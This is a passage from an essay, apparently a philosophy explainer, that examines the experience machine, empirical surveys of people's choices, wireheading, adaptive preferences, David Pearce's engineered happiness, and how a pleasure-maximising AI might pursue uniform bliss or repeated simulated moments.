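His 1989 example, which involves no machine, is that few parents would wish their child a life full of satisfaction in which friends secretly sneer at the child's work, a spouse is unfaithful and the child's own children detest them, even if the child never found out.

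The experience machine argument is weaker than many textbooks suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that most people's concern for reality is at most evidence, not proof, that reality is good for them. Treating it as evidence assumes that people care about reality because it is valuable. If something else explains why they refuse the machine, the evidence is much weaker.

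### What people choose in experiments

In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

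If people valued reality as highly as Nozick thought, more of them should have chosen the real life in Monaco. De Brigard attributed their choices to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. He makes the same case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also appeals to people's dislike of risk.

Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains how this bias could produce both sets of answers. People tend to value a gain about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Suppose someone's real life is worth 10 and life in the machine is worth 15. Giving up the 10 feels like losing 20, so they stay out. For someone already in the machine, leaving would feel like losing 30, so they would turn down a real life worth 25. Weijers also cites experiments in which researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar. Only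 about a tenth swapped when they had the chance.

De Brigard's figures are less reliable than they look. He had 24 students in each group, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one person. The Internet Encyclopedia gives 13 per cent as the result of reversing the thought experiment, but that figure comes only from the prison version and may mostly show that people dislike prison. De Brigard also did not ask his participants Nozick's original question. Another critic, Basil Smith, pointed out that leaving the machine means losing everyone one has ever known, which is a reasonable objection to leaving.

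Weijers ran a larger study for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Of 79 students who answered Nozick's original question, 84 per cent chose reality. Other students advised a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. They had to ignore the effects on his family and assume that the machine worked perfectly. About 55 per cent said he should choose the machine.

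The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher for Boris than in Nozick's version. Slides from Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, attribute 16 points of the difference to removing distractions from the scenario, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making the machine and reality equally familiar. The last change most directly tests status quo bias, so the bias explains a substantial part of the refusals but probably not most of them.

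It also doesn't explain the other 45 per cent, who chose reality for Boris although it was no more familiar to him and would be much less enjoyable. A convinced hedonist would have had no reason to do that.

People who say they prefer reality may partly want to stay with particular people. In an online survey, Weijers found that 42 per cent of 140 Americans would accept a place in an experience machine. Among 101 others who read that all their friends and relatives had already entered such machines, 68 per cent would accept. This result is also compatible with hedonism, because a world without friends is less pleasant, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. People who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, but Weijers had tested many traits and not yet corrected for the number of tests.

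In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 participants whether a man named Boris should choose a real life or an equally happy one in an experience machine. Of these, 73 said he should choose the real life. The survey did not let people answer that the lives were equally good, but it asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

A better objection is that someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality when they lose no pleasure by doing so, in case they are wrong. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. The objection does not apply to Weijers's version, in which reality meant much less pleasure for Boris and nearly half the students still chose it for him.

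Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. This fits De Brigard's results, since far more students said they would leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for one in prison. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, also treats the answers as trade-offs, which makes them poor evidence about what is good for people.

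Philosophers are not much better than other people at answering questions about the experience machine. Löhr (2018) found in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* that they gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of other people misread or resisted the set-up, for example by worrying about dependants they had been told to ignore.

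### A pill and a pure pleasure machine

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine in Nozick's thought experiment with a pill, and the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world with their real friends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it therefore tests something different, whether people want their feelings to suit their circumstances. That is a fair criticism of the pill as a test of Nozick's argument, but the pill resembles some proposals for engineered happiness more closely than the machine does.

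In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) thinks that Nozick's experience machine is a poor test of hedonism because it offers much more than pleasure, including the experience of pursuing truth or beauty. Inglis instead describes a machine that gives every sentient being a constant high like that of heroin, with no imaginary world. Only 5.3 per cent of study participants at a Chinese university called this a good future that we should want to achieve.

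Her scenario is the closest of these to what a pleasure-maximising AI might bring about. Hedonists can reply that her question was about the future of the world and so prompted moral judgements, whereas hedonism about welfare concerns how well a life goes for the person living it. Participants may also have imagined that constant pleasure would be boring or disgusting, although by definition it would be neither.

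Different people answered different questions in these surveys, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, most respondents accepted a pill that improves how life feels, while almost none accepted a machine that replaces life with feeling. This is what we would expect if people have little objection to feeling wonderful but strongly object to losing everything else.

### Wanting the wire after the operation

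Suppose a surgeon implants a wire in someone who has refused it. Afterwards the patient is delighted and would fight to keep it. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* points out that if later preferences count, the patient's wish to keep the wire may be stronger than the earlier wish to avoid it, so the operation could seem justified.

If this gratitude counted as consent, any treatment powerful enough to make people grateful for it would be justified. B-19 protested whenever someone took his device away, but his protests do not show that he had freely agreed to Heath's experiment.

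Jeff Kaufman's essay gives a counterexample to the obvious remedy, which is to count only the preferences people have beforehand. In a society where pregnant women drink heavily, someone might say that the baby doesn't care. An early foetus has no preferences, but it will become a child who does, and it would be wrong to ignore that child.

Preference theorists have a good answer. They can say that we have reason to satisfy the preferences that people have or will have anyway, but no reason to create new preferences just to satisfy them. The child will exist and have preferences whether or not the mother drinks, and her drinking would frustrate many of them. The patient will want the wire only if the surgeon operates, so leaving the patient alone frustrates nobody.

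*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson in which a pill would replace the things a man cares about with others he would find more satisfying. He would have no false beliefs about his life. Suppose his present desires have a total strength of 100 and he can satisfy 60 of it, while after taking the pill he could satisfy 95 out of 100. A theory that adds up satisfaction favours the pill. If his present desires have special standing, however, taking the pill sacrifices 60 points of what he cares about, and the 95 points it creates do not make up for them.

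Applied strictly, this protection gives a teacher no credit for helping a child to love music, and it might hold a woman of 40 to the wish she had at eight to drive trains. Its defenders need to let old preferences lapse when people change through experience and reflection, but not when a surgeon changes them with a wire, so they have to say which kinds of change are legitimate.

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, offers one way to tell, which is to look at what people want to want. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. The woman who begged her family to limit her access to her brain stimulator was in a similar position. A willing addict is glad to have the craving and, as *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, would try to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton" addict, who has no preference about which desire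 to act on.

The distinction explains what is wrong with compulsion, but a strong enough treatment could turn an unwilling addict into a willing one by changing both levels of desire. Frankfurt has a partial answer. He thinks that even the willing addict's will is not free, because the addict would still take the drug if they came to oppose the craving. The same is true of a wirehead who could not give up the wire, however happy they are. This objection would not apply to a wirehead who was able to switch the wire off and chose not to.

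Jon Elster and Martha Nussbaum worried about contentment for a different reason. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster argued that people's preferences may shrink to fit what is available without their noticing, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what one can have. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described women in southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet had apparently not thought of their situation as unjust until a government programme encouraged them to. She concluded that satisfaction is not enough to show that someone's life is going well.

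A wirehead's contentment is poor evidence that nothing is missing from their life, because the wire has removed the desire for whatever is missing. The wirehead could still have friends and interesting work but no longer wants them. Aesop's fox gives up on grapes for a different reason, that he can't have them, but his contentment is equally poor evidence.

This argument can be used to dismiss anyone's happiness. A man who loses his sight and later says that his life is as good as before may be right, and sighted people who attribute his opinion to adaptation may lack imagination. It would be fairer to let people compare. A wirehead could switch off the wire for long enough to get over its loss, spend some months with friends and work, and then choose. If they went back to the wire, that would be much better evidence than gratitude straight after the operation. It would not be conclusive,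 since the months without the wire might be miserable for the same reasons that first made it attractive.

### David Pearce and engineered happiness

The philosopher David Pearce wants to use genetic engineering to abolish suffering in people and animals. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he complains that opponents imagine only two versions of a painless future. One is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where a drug called soma keeps people contented in a shallow, static society. The other is a rat pressing a lever until it dies. Pearce rejects both and proposes "gradients" of well-being, in which people would still feel better at some times than at others but never feel bad.

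Suppose moods today range from −5 to 5. Uniform bliss would hold everyone at 10, while Pearce's version might let moods vary between 5 and 10. Under his version, someone's mood would fall from 9 to 6 after a quarrel with a friend, which would still prompt them to make up, but a person fixed at 10 would get no such signal. Pearce also argues that dopamine-raising drugs tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding, so happier people might be more active and have more varied lives.

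Pearce challenges his opponents to say what right they would have to make others suffer once suffering became optional. This argument is strong when the alternative is severe depression or chronic pain. Most of the experience-machine results do not count against it, because the descendants he imagines would stay in the real world, like the people who took the pill.

Pearce's science is less secure. He claims that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes boring, but this claim, like the similar one in *Wireheading Done Right*, relies mostly on evidence of wanting. But his goal does not depend on electrodes or dopamine, and he regards drugs and electrodes as temporary substitutes for genetic changes.

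Nozick gives the best philosophical objection. He wrote in 1989 that people want a life to which happiness is a fitting response. Someone who feels fairly cheerful at a close friend's funeral seems to have missed something. Pearce could answer that people can miss a friend, honour them and look after the friend's children without being in agony. We do not usually think that naturally cheerful people love their friends less.

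A pleasure-maximising AI, however, would not aim for Pearce's varied future. If moods between 5 and 10 average 8, uniform bliss at 10 would give each person a quarter more pleasure. The AI would keep the variation only if it helped people survive or increased the total in some other way. Anyone who would choose Pearce's version even if uniform bliss were safe must value something besides the amount of pleasure.

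### Maximising pleasure without happy lives

At present, anyone who wants more pleasure in the world has to give it to a person or animal with a life beyond that moment. A machine that could build conscious minds could instead simulate a man at the moment his girlfriend agrees to marry him, and run that minute again and again. Simulating the years in which they met and fell in love would use far more computing power for little extra pleasure. The most efficient option might be to copy something like a butterfly's pleasure at a flower trillions of times.

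People who hope for a future full of happy lives usually imagine friendships, memories and plans. Maximising pleasure requires none of these unless they are the most efficient way to produce it.

A similar problem arises within a single life. Kraut (2024) discusses a thought experiment, named after the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, about an oyster that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. If the oyster lives long enough, its total pleasure will exceed that of the best human life. For example, if its pleasure is a hundredth as intense as that of a person who lives for 90 years, its total will pass the person's after 9,000 years. Few people would want to change places with it.

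The order of events makes no difference to a total either. Nozick compared a life that gets steadily happier with one that gets steadily less happy. If four stages of a life score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for happiness, the total is 20 in either order. Most people would choose the life that gets happier for themselves or their children, and would accept slightly less happiness overall to have it.

Some defenders of pleasure as a goal reply that only a being with memories and plans could be conscious, so pleasure would require something like a life. Nobody knows whether this is true, but anyone who would be relieved to learn that it is seems to care about lives as well as pleasure.

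A better reply for hedonists is that rival theories have the same problem. An AI that maximised satisfied preferences might create countless simple minds that each want one easy thing and get it. The problem may be adding up small goods without limit, rather than choosing pleasure as the good. People are also bad at imagining 9,000 years, and they may picture the oyster getting bored, though it never would.

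Objective-list theorists can avoid some of this by saying that certain goods exist only as part of a whole life. A friendship needs a shared past, for example, so no one could produce it in a one-minute loop. But they still have to explain why a contented wirehead's life is poor when it lacks nothing the wirehead cares about. Nozick's answer was that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it". A hedonist may call that a bare assertion, but has no deeper answer when asked why pleasure is good.
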